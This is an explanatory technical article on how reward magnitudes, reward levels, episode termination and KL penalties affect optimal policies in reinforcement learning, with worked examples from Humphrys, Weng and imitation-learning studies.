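# How reward magnitudes and the number of reward levels affect the optimal policy in reinforcement learning

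## Rewards, returns and optimal policies

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. Suppose an engineer trains a warehouse robot to carry parcels from the shelves to a packing table, and gives it a reward of 10 for each delivery and 0 at every other moment. The best way for the robot to behave would be the same if the reward for a delivery were 1,000. Proving this takes a few definitions and a short argument, which also shows which other changes to the rewards leave the best behavior unchanged.

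The usual model of such a problem is the Markov decision process, which Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, describes as having states, actions, probabilities of moving between states, a reward function and a discount factor. A state is a situation the agent can face, here the robot's position and whether it holds a parcel. An action is a choice available in that state, such as rolling forward or closing the gripper. "Markov" means that what happens next depends on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. If a low battery slows the robot down, for example, the state has to include the battery charge. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every state, or a probability to each action. Part of a policy might be to take the left aisle when holding a parcel at the junction.

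The reward is the number the agent receives at each time step. The return is the sum of all rewards from some moment on, with later rewards counting for less:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

The discount factor γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much less a later reward counts than an immediate one. At γ = 0.9, a delivery worth 10 now is worth 9 if it comes one step later and 7.29 if it comes three steps later. A robot that delivers a parcel on every third step forever has a return of 10 × (0.9² + 0.9⁵ + 0.9⁸ + …), or about 29.9. Discounting keeps the sum finite even though the job has no end. A reward of 1 on every step adds up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 at γ = 0.9 and 100 at γ = 0.99.

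Chance usually affects the return, so the value of a policy, V, is its expected return from a given starting state, averaged over all possible outcomes. A Q-value is the expected return when the agent first takes a particular action and then follows the policy. At the junction, "left aisle" and "right aisle" each have their own Q-value. An optimal policy is one whose value is at least as high as every other policy's from every starting state. Rawat notes that with finitely many states and actions and γ below 1, there is always an optimal policy that doesn't randomise. There may be several optimal policies, as when the two aisles are equally long and it makes no difference which one the robot takes.

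The problem determines which policies are optimal, and a particular learning algorithm may or may not find one. The results below compare how good policies are and do not cover how quickly an agent learns.

### Event rule and reward levels

A reward function consists of reward levels, which are the numbers it can return, and an event rule, which assigns a level to each event. Designers tend to write both in one line of code. For the warehouse robot, the levels are 10 and 0, and the event rule assigns the higher level to deliveries and the lower level to everything else.

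Raising a reward from 10 to 1,000 changes a level but not the event rule. If the robot is rewarded for gripping a parcel instead of delivering it, the event rule changes even though the levels stay the same. This second change can ruin the robot's behaviour, because the optimal policy may now be to pick up and put down the same parcel all day.

Weng (2017) formalizes the separation in *From Preference-Based to Multiobjective Sequential Decision-Making*. Weng considers a designer who knows which level each state and action earns but not what the levels are worth. Weng replaces each reward with a list that has one entry per level, with a 1 for the level the agent has just earned and a 0 for the others. Adding these lists up over time, with the usual discounting, gives an expected discounted count for each level and requires no reward values.

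Some treatments record only the average reward for each state and action, which hides the separate reward levels. For example, an action that gives 10 half the time and 0 the other half is recorded as 5, a reward it never gives. The counts below use the rewards the agent actually receives.

### A policy's value in discounted weights

Number the levels from best to worst, r1 > r2 > … > rn, and fix a policy and a starting state. The discounted weight of a level is the expected discounted number of times the policy receives it. For the best level,

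W1 = P(first reward is r1) + γ·P(second reward is r1) + γ²·P(third reward is r1) + …

where P stands for probability. W2 is the same sum for r2, and so on.

The value of the policy follows directly. At any one step, the expected reward is r1 times the probability of receiving r1, plus r2 times the probability of receiving r2, and so on down the list. Discount each step, add up all the steps, and collect the terms that belong to the same level:

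V = r1·W1 + r2·W2 + … + rn·Wn

*Markov Decision Processes with Ordinal Rewards* (Weng, 2011) writes the value of a single run as a weighted sum of the reward levels, where each level's weight is the discounted number of times it is received. Averaging over runs gives the same identity for a policy. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) applies the identity to individual state-action pairs, multiplying each pair's reward by the discounted number of visits to that pair and summing the results. Adding the visit counts of all pairs that earn the same reward level gives that level's weight.

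The weights depend on the policy, the starting state, the environment, the discount factor and the event rule, but not on the reward levels. So if a designer changes only the levels, every policy keeps the same weights, and putting the new levels into the same formula gives its new value.

The weights also have a fixed total in a continuing task, which is a task that never ends. Every step pays exactly one level, so the probabilities at each step add up to 1, and

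W1 + W2 + … + Wn = 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ)

No policy can increase this total. All a policy can do is move weight from one level to another.

In a small example from Rawat, a machine is either good or worn, and at each step its owner keeps it or replaces it. Keeping a good machine earns 1 and wears it out with probability one half. Keeping a worn machine earns 0.2, and it stays worn. Replacing a machine earns −0.5 and guarantees a good one at the next step. With γ = 0.9, the optimal policy keeps a good machine and replaces a worn one. Starting from a good machine, this policy has a weight of 6.8966 on the level 1 and 3.1034 on the level −0.5, and the owner never receives 0.2. The weights add up to 10, as they should, and the value is 6.8966 − 0.5 × 3.1034, or about 5.345. Never replacing the machine gives weights of about 1.818 on the level 1 and 8.182 on the level 0.2, which also add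 up to 10, but the value is only about 3.455.

### Why a positive affine change keeps the ranking

A positive affine change multiplies every reward by the same positive number a and then adds the same constant c, which may be negative, so each reward level r becomes a·r + c. Converting Celsius to Fahrenheit is a change of this kind, with a = 1.8 and c = 32.

Put the new levels into the value formula and separate the two parts:

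V′ = (a·r1 + c)·W1 + … + (a·rn + c)·Wn
= a·(r1·W1 + … + rn·Wn) + c·(W1 + … + Wn)
= a·V + c/(1 − γ)

Now compare two policies, A and B, from the same starting state. Both values contain the term c/(1 − γ), so it drops out of the difference:

V′(A) − V′(B) = a·(V(A) − V(B))

Since a is positive, the difference keeps its sign, so the better policy stays better and tied policies stay tied. This is true for every pair of policies and every starting state, so the ranking doesn't change and the same policies remain optimal.

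Humphrys, in *3-reward (or more) reward functions*, gives a helpful way to picture both halves of the result. Adding a constant to every reward gives the agent the same extra reward at every time step whatever it does, so the addition gives it no reason to prefer one action to another. Multiplying every reward by a positive number changes the unit of measurement.

Weng's 2017 paper also regroups the value formula in a way that makes the role of the gaps between levels visible. For three levels it becomes

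V = r3/(1 − γ) + (r2 − r3)·(W1 + W2) + (r1 − r2)·W1

In a continuing task, the first term is the same for every policy, so only the gaps can affect how policies compare. Adding a constant to the rewards does not change the gaps, and multiplying the rewards by *a* scales every gap by the same factor.

Changing the robot's rewards from 10 and 0 to 1,000 and 0 is a positive affine change with a = 100 and c = 0, so every policy's value is multiplied by 100 and the best route stays the same. With only two reward levels, every change that keeps their order is a positive affine one. But if the robot also receives −5 for hitting a shelf, raising only the delivery reward to 1,000 widens the gap between the delivery reward and 0 but not the gap between 0 and −5, and the proof no longer applies. Haeusler (2013) covers both cases in an exercise in *RL theory II*, where students work out what happens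 to the optimal policy when every reward becomes k·r + d, and then when only the highest reward increases.

Another common proof uses Q-values. The optimal Q-values satisfy the Bellman optimality equation, in which the Q-value of an action equals the expected immediate reward plus γ times the expected value of the highest Q-value available in the next state. *Optimal value function of scaled rewards*, a short online note, uses the fact that multiplying several numbers by a positive constant multiplies their maximum by the same constant. The old Q-values times the constant therefore solve the equation for the scaled rewards. Adding c to every reward works similarly. If every Q-value goes up by c/(1 − γ), the right-hand side goes up by c + γc/(1 − γ), which also equals c/(1 − γ).

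This second proof covers only optimal Q-values, so it establishes less than the argument from weights, which covers all policies. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) constructs a change to the reward function that preserves the set of optimal policies when the discount factor changes, but can reorder the suboptimal ones. That order matters for an agent that never quite reaches the optimum. A positive affine change also preserves the order of the suboptimal policies.

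The multiplier a must be positive. If a is negative, the difference in value between any two policies changes sign, so their ranking reverses and the best policy becomes the worst. A lemma in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* states that the optimal policies for a reward function are the ones that minimise value when every reward changes sign. In the Bellman equation, the maximum becomes a minimum. For the warehouse robot, a stray minus sign in the code would make the ideal policy one that avoids deliveries altogether. If a is zero, all reward levels become equal and every policy ties. *Signal Temporal Logic-Guided Apprenticeship Learning* (2023) states its result as invariance under "affine transformations" in general, which is too broad, though its proof restricts the multiplier to positive constants.

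An example from Weng's 2011 paper has two states and a discount factor of 0.5. In state 1, the agent chooses between actions a and b. Action a earns the middle reward level and stays in state 1. Action b earns the top level, then stays in state 1 or moves to state 2 with equal probability. The only action in state 2 earns the bottom level and returns to state 1. Each level's weight is the expected discounted number of times the agent earns it. Starting from state 1, always choosing a gives the middle level a weight of 2, while always choosing b gives the top level 1.6 and the bottom level 0.4. The weights total 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2 under either policy. If the top, middle and bottom levels are worth 2, 1 and 0, the policy values are 2 for a and 3.2 for b. The same weights give the values for any other choice of reward levels.

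| Change | Levels | Value of always b | Value of always a | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2, 1, 0 | 3.2 | 2 | b |
| Multiply by 3, add 4 | 10, 7, 4 | 17.6 | 14 | b |
| Multiply by −1 | −2, −1, 0 | −3.2 | −2 | a |

In the second row, the constant adds 4/(1 − 0.5) = 8 to both values, and b's lead over a triples from 1.2 to 3.6.

### Continuing and episodic tasks

The warehouse robot has a continuing task. *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu, 2025) describes these as tasks in which the interaction continues without breaking up into episodes. It says they are common in real applications, for instance where nobody can reset the environment to a starting position, but that researchers understand the behaviour of modern algorithms much better in episodic tasks. An episodic task, such as a game of chess or a trip through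 a maze, ends at a time the agent's actions can influence. *Extending Differential Temporal Difference Methods for Episodic Problems* (De Asis, Elsayed and He, 2026) defines the return for both kinds. The sum stops at the final step in an episodic task, where γ may equal 1, but continues forever in a continuing task, where γ has to be below 1. The proof for positive affine changes assumed a continuing task.

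## Two reward values: why only their order matters

In a continuing task with two reward levels, any two reward values give the same optimal policy, as long as the better event gets the larger one. Humphrys (1997) proves this as Theorem C.1 of a Cambridge doctoral thesis, *Action Selection methods using Reinforcement Learning*. If the reward is r when some good event happens and s at every other step, Q-learning arrives at the same policy for any values of r and s with r greater than s.

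In Q-learning, which Watkins introduced in 1989, the agent keeps a table of estimated Q-values. After each step, it moves the estimate for the action it has just taken towards the reward it received plus γ times the highest estimate in the next state. Watkins and Dayan proved in 1992 that these estimates converge to the optimal Q-values if the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often and shrinks its adjustments at a suitable rate. Theorem C.1 is about the policy after convergence, but the reward values can still affect performance before then. *Reward Centering* (2024) reports that standard methods do much worse when a constant is added to every reward.

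Humphrys does not claim the theorem is new, and describes most of the results in the thesis's appendices as "either well-known or trivial". The more general fact about positive affine changes was also standard. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* calls it, in passing, "familiar from utility theory", and *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* (2019) derives it in one line from the linearity of expectation. The two-level proof is still useful because it shows which quantities have to cancel.

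### The proof

Start with a world without chance. In state x the agent takes action a and then acts optimally, and every step pays either r or s. Let c be the sum of the discount factors (1, γ, γ² and so on) for the steps that pay r, and d the sum for the steps that pay s. Then

Q(x,a) = c·r + d·s

A different action b leads to a different sequence of rewards, with its own sums e and f:

Q(x,b) = e·r + f·s

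These sums are discounted weights: c and e belong to the good event, d and f to everything else. Since every step pays one level or the other, c + d and e + f both equal 1/(1 − γ). It follows that d − f = −(c − e). Subtracting the Q-value of b from the Q-value of a therefore leaves

(c − e)(r − s)

Because r − s is positive, the difference has the same sign as c − e. Changing the two reward values while keeping r > s can change the size of the difference but not its sign.

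Humphrys points out that c and e need not be integers, so c − e is not simply the number of extra good events that action a brings. The worse action may yield r at some steps where the better one yields s, and the two reward sequences may differ at infinitely many steps.

When rewards depend on chance, Humphrys multiplies each discount factor in c by the probability of receiving r at that step, and each one in d by the probability of receiving s, as in the definition of W1 and W2. The two probabilities at each step add up to 1, so c + d still equals 1/(1 − γ), and the rest of the argument is unchanged.

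Suppose the warehouse robot carries several parcels and keeps returning to a junction with two routes, each three steps long. On route A it makes deliveries on the second and third steps, and on route B it makes one delivery, on the first step. With γ = 0.9, the deliveries on a single trip have a total weight of 0.9 + 0.81 = 1.71 on route A and 1 on route B, so the optimal policy always takes A. Over the whole future, this gives c = 1.71/(1 − 0.9³) ≈ 6.310. Taking B once and A ever after gives e = 1 + 0.9³ × 6.310 ≈ 5.600, so c − e = 0.71.

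Humphrys uses the pairs (10, 9) and (10, 0) to illustrate the theorem, and two other pairs from the thesis fit the same example:

| Levels (r, s) | Gap r − s | Q-value of A | Q-value of B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 0) | 10 | 63.10 | 56.00 | 7.10 |
| (8, 5) | 3 | 68.93 | 66.80 | 2.13 |
| (2, 0) | 2 | 12.62 | 11.20 | 1.42 |
| (10, 9) | 1 | 96.31 | 95.60 | 0.71 |

Route A is better in every row, always by 0.71 times the gap. With levels 10 and 9, the robot gets almost as much reward for delivering nothing as for delivering a parcel, but its optimal route is the same.

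### Maximising a single weight

The proof assumes that the agent's optimal behaviour after its first action stays the same when the reward levels change, which is close to what it is meant to prove. Humphrys fixes r and s before calculating the sums, but the sums depend on that later behaviour, so c − e stays constant at other levels only if the behaviour does too. In the example, e is about 5.600 because the robot returns to route A after one trip along B. If it stayed on B forever, e would be about 3.690.

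Comparing whole policies closes this gap in the argument. With two levels, W2 is whatever remains of the total after W1, so the value of any policy is

V = r·W1 + s·W2 = s/(1 − γ) + (r − s)·W1

The first term is again the same for every policy, and r − s is positive, so ranking policies by value means ranking them by W1, which does not depend on r or s. An optimal agent makes the good event happen as often and as early as it can, and γ determines how it trades off frequency against timing.

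The same conclusion follows from the result on positive affine changes, because such a change can turn any two levels into any other two in the same order. We can turn (r, s) into (r′, s′) by multiplying both levels by (r′ − s′)/(r − s) and then adding the constant that brings the lower one to s′. Going from (10, 9) to (10, 0), for example, means multiplying by 10 and subtracting 90. In lecture notes at Dublin City University, Humphrys goes from (10, 5) to (5, 0) by subtracting 5, then to (2, 0) by multiplying by 2/5, then to (5, 3) by adding 3.

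When the agent acts only once, the weight of the good event is its probability. This is common in training language models, where a program checks the model's answer and gives a reward of 1 if it is valid and 0 if not. *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the expected reward is then the probability of success. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that every policy that produces only valid answers therefore gets the maximum expected reward of 1. A model that always repeats one valid answer gets the same expected reward as a model that spreads its choices over all of them. Raising the reward for a valid answer to 100 would keep the two equal, since both policies give the good event the same weight.

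These results hold only if the event rule and the discount factor stay fixed while the levels change, and the total weight is the same for all policies. The event rule determines which events the weights count. The discount factor can change which route is better. On a single trip, route A gives deliveries a weight of γ + γ² and route B gives them 1, so A is better only when γ is above about 0.618. At γ = 0.5 the robot should take B for every pair with r above s. If an action could end the task early, the total weights c + d and e + f might differ, and the lower level s would no longer cancel. Humphrys avoids this by assuming that γ is below 1 and the world never stops, and argues that a lifelike artificial world would have no absorbing states (states the agent can never leave).

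### Several agents in one body

The sizes of r and s matter again in the system for which Humphrys proved the theorem. The thesis is about action selection, the problem of choosing from moment to moment between conflicting goals. A household robot, for example, may have to vacuum the floor, recharge and watch for intruders with a single body. *W-learning* (Humphrys, 1995) proposes giving each goal its own Q-learning agent with its own reward function, and letting the agents compete for control of the body.

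At each step, every agent proposes its best action along with a number, its W-value for the current state. (W-values are unrelated to the discounted weights W1 and W2.) The robot carries out the proposal with the highest W-value, and the agent that made it is the leader in that state. Each of the other agents then compares what it expected from its own action with what it got from the leader's, and adjusts its W-value:

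Wᵢ(x) ← (1 − α)·Wᵢ(x) + α·[Qᵢ(x,aᵢ) − (rᵢ + γ·max Qᵢ(y,b))]

Here aᵢ is the action that agent i proposed, rᵢ the reward it received, y the next state, and α a learning rate between 0 and 1. The maximum is over the actions b available in y. The W-value settles at the agent's average loss when its proposed action isn't taken. The algorithm doesn't update the leader's W-value. The leader's average loss is zero, so updates would lower its W-value until another agent took the lead, and the leader would keep changing.

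Theorem C.2 in the thesis shows how r and s affect this contest. An agent's expected loss is the difference between its Q-values for the action it proposed and the action the leader took, which the earlier proof showed equals (c − e)(r − s). So for a given leader, the W-value is proportional to the gap r − s. The last column of the table gives the W-values that four delivery agents with different levels would reach if they all proposed route A but some other agent kept sending the warehouse robot down route B. An agent with levels (8, 5) has a higher W-value than one with (2, 0), which has a higher W-value than one with (10, 9). The (10, 9) agent has the largest Q-values of the four but the smallest expected loss.

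The gap is only one of the two factors. An agent with a small gap can still win a state if it would lose many good events under the leader's action. If every action suits an agent equally well, it may not contest the state even when its gap is large.

Adding a constant to both reward levels doesn't affect an agent's strength. Humphrys notes that (1.5, 1.1) and (0.4, 0) are the same agent in W-learning. The constant would matter if agents bid their Q-values, an alternative Humphrys also tests. In the warehouse example, the (10, 9) agent would then bid 96.31 and beat the other three, because its bid would include the guaranteed reward of 9 per step.

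Humphrys tried W-learning on a simulated house robot with eight agents, each earning its own reward r for its good event and 0 otherwise. Because of Theorem C.1, the agents had to learn their Q-values only once, with every r set to 1. The program then multiplied those Q-values by each new set of rewards. It had to relearn the W-values each time, because strengthening one agent can change which agent leads and therefore what the others lose. A genetic algorithm, which keeps and recombines the best candidates, searched for good sets of rewards over 30 generations. The best set gave 0.93 to the agent that looks for dirt, 0.60 to the one that looks for strangers and 0.01 to the one that follows walls.

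This version of W-learning averaged 13.446 points per 100 steps, compared with 6.285 for a single Q-learner trained directly on the overall score. Bidding with raw Q-values averaged 15.313. Humphrys suggests that the simulated house contained few of the conflicts in which W-learning should have an advantage, and he does not regard the experiments as definitive.

Badly chosen rewards can make such a robot behave badly even though they don't change any agent's own policy. Humphrys explains in *W-learning with subspaces (test in House Robot)* that if the wall-following agent earns 1 and the others earn 0.001, the robot spends all its time standing still with a wall in view. He considered measuring each loss in standard deviations of the agent's Q-values, which would make the size of the rewards irrelevant. He rejected the idea because it would leave the designer no easy way to make one agent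 stronger than another.

Later users of W-learning also had to consider reward scale. Rosero, Cardozo and Dusparic (2024), in *Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning Optimisation in Autonomous Systems*, used a neural-network version to configure a web server, with one agent for response time and another for cost. Both measures ran from 0 to 1, and any value above 0.5 became a penalty of 2. Rosero and colleagues acknowledge that this penalty may overemphasise the two objectives. Their system responded slightly faster on average than a single learner trained on the sum of the two rewards, but at a higher cost. The differences were small compared with the variation in the results.

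Simpkins and Isbell (2019), in *Composable Modular Reinforcement Learning*, tested the effect of scale on a simulated rabbit with two modules, each with two reward levels. The food module earns 1 for eating and −0.1 otherwise, and the wolf module earns −1 for meeting the wolf and 0.1 otherwise. A standard method adds the modules' Q-values and takes the action with the highest total. When they multiplied the wolf module's rewards by 10, the rabbit's overall score under this method fell. The change would not affect the optimal policy of a rabbit with only the wolf module, but with both modules it gave avoiding the wolf more weight relative to finding food.

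Their remedy is an arbitrator, another learning agent that decides which module to follow in each state. It does not use the modules' Q-values, so rescaling a module did not hurt performance. The arbitrator's own reward must therefore set the trade-off between food and safety. Simpkins and Isbell set this reward at 0 for meeting the wolf, 0.5 for a step that avoids it without eating, and 1 for finding food. Because there are three levels, changing the middle value can change the optimal policy.

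## When the sizes of two rewards do matter

The two-level theorem assumes a task that never ends and an agent that maximises only expected return. If either assumption fails, the optimal policy can depend on the values of the two rewards as well as on which one is larger.

### Episodes that can end

Suppose an agent can quit in one step or walk to a goal in five, with no discounting. If the step that reaches the goal earns 1 and every other step earns 0, walking returns 1 and quitting returns 0, so the agent should walk. If we subtract 1 from both reward levels, reaching the goal earns 0 and every other step earns −1. Walking then returns −4, because each of its first four steps earns −1, while quitting returns −1, so the agent should quit. In a continuing task, the same subtraction would not change the optimal policy.

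Subtracting 1 from rewards of 0 and 1 matters here because the designer has left a third reward level unwritten, the 0 that an agent effectively collects at every step forever once its episode ends. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) makes this explicit with a standard notation in which the end of an episode moves the agent to an absorbing state, where every step earns 0. The subtraction changes the written rewards to -1 and 0 but leaves the reward in the absorbing state at 0. This is now the best available reward, and the agent can collect it forever by ending the episode.

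The value formula shows the same thing. Call the two levels r and s again, and let L = W1 + W2 be the expected discounted number of steps before the episode ends. Then

V = (r − s)·W1 + s·L

In a continuing task, L is the same for every policy, so the last term cancels, but here the policy can change L. Walking has W1 = 1 and L = 5, and quitting has W1 = 0 and L = 1, so walking is better only if r − s is greater than −4s. If r − s is 1, the switching point is s = −0.25. If each ordinary step has a reward of −1, the goal reward must be greater than 3 for walking to be better.

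A positive s causes the opposite problem. Consider an agent one step from the goal, with r > s > 0. Finishing now earns r, while waiting one step and then finishing earns s + γr, so waiting is better whenever s > (1 − γ)r. At γ = 0.99, waiting is better if the step bonus is more than 1% of the goal reward. The agent faces the same choice at every later step, so it never finishes.

Even when there is only one reward level, its value can change the optimal policy. *DERAIL* (2020), a set of diagnostic tests for learning algorithms, includes two tasks in which the agent can either move between two states until time runs out or leave for a terminal state. The agent should keep moving between the two states in the task where every reward is +1, and leave at once in the task where every reward is −1. If neither task had a terminal state, all policies would earn the same return.

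### Evidence from imitation learning

Both failures are well documented in imitation learning, where an agent learns to copy an expert's demonstrations. In a popular method called generative adversarial imitation learning, a second network, the discriminator, estimates the probability D that a state and action came from the expert and not the agent. The method then turns D into a reward, commonly with either −log(1 − D) or log D. Both formulas give higher rewards for more expert-like actions, but −log(1 − D) is never below the zero reward that follows the end of an episode, while log D is never above it.

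Kostrikov and colleagues give an example in which the expert moves from state 1 to state 2 and then to a goal, but the agent can also step back from state 2 to state 1. Under the positive formula, a trained discriminator gives a reward of about 0.30 for the first move, 0.48 for reaching the goal and roughly 0 for stepping back. At γ = 0.99, the expert's path has a return of about 0.77, while a path that steps back once before finishing has a return of about 1.06, so the agent gets a higher return by not copying the expert.

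They also trained Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose episode ends when it gets into a bad pose, with D fixed at 0.5. Fixing D makes the reward a positive constant that contains no information about the expert. Hopper still reached about a third of the expert's score, more than a policy trained directly to predict the expert's actions. On simulated robot-arm tasks that required finishing quickly, the same positive reward formula failed completely, even with a trained discriminator and 600 demonstrations.

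Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, call the two failures survival bias and termination bias. They compared reward formulas on five small grid worlds. In Empty and DoorKey, only reaching the goal ends the episode early. In the other three, a mistake such as touching lava or opening the wrong door can also end it early. The table gives the success rates for each formula.

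| Reward | Empty | DoorKey | GoToDoor | RedBlueDoors | DistShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −log(1 − D), never negative | 3% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| log D, never positive | 100% | 100% | 93% | 83% | 85% |
| log 0.5, a negative constant | 100% | 25% | 38% | 0% | 65% |
| Learned reward after the end | 100% | 83% | 26% | 70% | 76% |
| log D − log(1 − D), either sign | 100% | 100% | 97% | 91% | 97% |

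With positive rewards, the agents stayed in the grid until time ran out. The negative constant contains no information about the task, but agents trained with it solve Empty every time because reaching the goal is the only way to stop the penalties. A single level of −1 per step can therefore be a sensible reward when only success ends the episode. Scherer, Watson and colleagues (2026) used it for the reinforcement-learning baselines in the robot experiments of *Coherent Off-Policy Improvement of Large Behavior Models with Learned Rewards*. The negative constant never worked in RedBlueDoors, where the agent has to open a red door and then a blue one, because opening the blue door ends the episode even if the red door is still closed.

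The last two rows of the table are competing remedies. Kostrikov and colleagues let the discriminator learn a reward for the absorbing state, so that ending an episode earns more when the expert would have ended it too. Jena and colleagues prefer a formula whose rewards can be positive or negative, and it did best in their tests. However, they compared it with their own variant of Kostrikov and colleagues' method, ran each method only three times, and used only tasks that the agent should finish. Kostrikov and colleagues had already criticised the formula because the discriminator easily recognises the agent's actions early in training, so most rewards are negative and the agent learns to end its episodes.

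Assuming a value of zero after termination has caused bias in other settings too. *LS-IQ* (2023) corrects an imitation learning method that assumed absorbing states have a value of zero. *Intentionally-underestimated Value Function at Terminal State for Temporal-difference Learning with Mis-designed Reward* (2023) describes the same bias in ordinary reinforcement learning, where it is standard to set the value after termination to zero to represent "no information".

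Learning a reward function from human judgements raises a related difficulty. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) examines the common assumption that people compare two equally long pieces of behaviour by their total reward. Adding a constant to every reward raises both totals equally, so a reward function learned from these comparisons could be off by any constant. This matters because if a task gives a reward of −1 per step until the agent reaches a goal, adding 2 to each reward makes every optimal policy avoid the goal. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) suggests treating the end of the task as an absorbing state with endless zero-reward steps, which determines the constant.

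### Episodic tasks where only the order matters

If all episodes have the same length, L is the same for every policy and the theorem holds again. In the opening example, suppose an agent that quits has to stay for the remaining four steps and receives s on each. Quitting then returns 5s and walking returns 4s + r, so walking is better for every r above s.

The size of r also doesn't matter if the lower level is zero, because V is then r·W1. The optimal policy is the same for every positive r, though it may not be the one the designer wanted. Jena and colleagues consider a perfect discriminator that gives R for each expert action and 0 for anything else. One step from the goal, the agent can receive R and finish, or it can alternate wrong and right actions forever and receive R on every second step. The second plan has a value of γR/(1 − γ²), which is more than R whenever γ is above about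 0.618, however large R is. If the upper level is zero instead, every negative s gives the same optimal policy, which in the opening example is to quit. Multiplying both levels by the same positive number leaves the optimal policy unchanged in any episodic task, since zero stays zero.

The theorem also holds if each episode pays exactly one undiscounted reward, r for success or s for failure, as when a program grades a single answer. The value is then s + (r − s)·P(success). With discounting, the theorem would fail if s were negative, because the agent could gain by postponing failure. At γ = 0.9, a penalty of 1 postponed by ten steps counts as only about 0.35. Reward sizes also matter when the agent can quit for a separate reward. In *Knowing When to Quit*, Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026) let a language model stop partway through its reasoning for a fixed reward, while a correct answer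 earns 1 and a wrong one 0. The model should stop when the expected value of continuing falls below the reward for quitting, so the size of this third reward affects the optimal policy.

In other discounted episodic tasks, a designer can still add a constant c to every reward without changing the optimal policy by also adding it to the zero rewards implied after the episode ends. To do this, the designer adds c to the reward at every step except the last and c/(1 − γ) to the reward at the last step, which accounts for all the steps that would have followed. With c = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, the last reward increases by 10.

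Potential-based shaping adds γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state) to each reward, where Φ is a function of the state. It preserves the optimal policies of an episodic task if Φ is zero at terminal states. Both *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) and *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adopt this condition. Adding a constant c to every reward violates it, because this corresponds to Φ = −c/(1 − γ) in every state, including terminal ones. Adding c/(1 − γ) instead of c on the final step satisfies the condition by making Φ zero at terminal states.

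### Penalties for leaving a reference policy

Even when episodes cause no trouble, the objective may contain more than reward. Developers who train a language model with reinforcement learning often penalise it for moving away from the model they started with, called the reference policy. For a given prompt, the new policy q then maximises

J(q) = expected reward − β·KL(q ‖ π_ref)

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of log(q(y)/π_ref(y)) over answers y drawn from q. It is zero when the two policies agree and positive otherwise. The coefficient β sets how strongly the objective penalizes q for moving away from π_ref.

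*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) finds the optimum with a Lagrange multiplier k, which keeps the probabilities adding up to 1. At the maximum, the derivative with respect to each q(y) is zero:

reward(y) − β·(log(q(y)/π_ref(y)) + 1) + k = 0

Solving for q(y) gives

q*(y) = π_ref(y)·exp(reward(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Putting q* back into the objective turns it into J(q) = β·log Z − β·KL(q ‖ q*). Since the divergence is zero only when q equals q*, there is exactly one optimal policy.

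With two reward levels, the formula multiplies the probability of every successful answer by exp(r/β) and that of every failure by exp(s/β), then divides both by Z. The odds of success, meaning the probability of success divided by the probability of failure, therefore change by a simple factor:

new odds = old odds × exp((r − s)/β)

For a reference policy that succeeds 20% of the time, the old odds are 0.25.

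| Levels (r, s) | β | Odds multiplied by | Optimal success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 2.718 | 40.5% |
| (10, 9) | 1 | 2.718 | 40.5% |
| (10, 0) | 1 | 22,026 | 99.98% |
| (1, 0) | 0.1 | 22,026 | 99.98% |

The pairs (10, 9) and (10, 0), which Humphrys used to show that only order matters, now lead to very different behaviour. Adding a constant to both levels still has no effect, because it cancels in the odds. *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) notes that multiplying the rewards and β by the same positive number also preserves the optimum. With two levels, the rewards therefore affect the optimum only through their gap divided by β. The size of the gap the designer chose stops mattering if training uses group normalisation, which subtracts the mean reward of several attempts at one prompt and divides by the standard deviation of those rewards.

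Real training can end up far from this optimum. A penalty coefficient of 1 is very large in practice, and *ARMOR* (2026) uses it as a stress test. *PrAg-PO* (2026) tried 0.04, which it describes as substantially larger than its usual setting. For a coefficient of 0.04, a reward gap of 1 and a 20% starting point, the formula gives an optimal failure rate below one in ten billion. In the *PrAg-PO* experiment, the penalty delayed the collapse of training but kept the model too close to its starting point and lowered its accuracy.

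When a prompt has more than one valid answer, infinitely many policies produce only valid answers, and the penalty also breaks the tie between them. Dymetman's *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* shows that as β shrinks towards zero, the optimum approaches the "filtered model", which is the reference policy with its invalid answers removed. In his example, the reference policy gives five answers with probabilities 0.10, 0.22, 0.18, 0.25 and 0.25, and only the first three are valid. The filtered model gives those three with probabilities 0.20, 0.44 and 0.36, which keeps their original proportions.

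Dymetman recommends choosing a target success rate and calculating β from it, because the same β produces different success rates with different reference policies. With rewards of 1 and 0, reaching a 90% success rate requires a β of about 0.228 if the reference policy succeeds 10% of the time, but about 0.455 if it succeeds half the time.

A real model may be unable to represent the filtered model, in which case the size of the gap can affect how varied its answers are. Dymetman tests this on three-symbol sequences that are valid if the first and last symbols match. The policy's choice of last symbol depends only on the middle one, so it can't reproduce all nine valid sequences in the right proportions. When the gap divided by β is 5, the trained policy puts 97% of its probability on three sequences. When it is 10, the policy puts 97% on one. Other policies of the same type come much closer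 to the filtered model, but the closest by one of his measures produces valid sequences only about 39% of the time. Variety and validity conflict in this example, and a larger gap favours validity.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also traces this narrowing to the reward part of the objective and finds that the KL penalty only opposes it. It proposes dividing each outcome's reward by its probability, so that repeating a common answer earns less.

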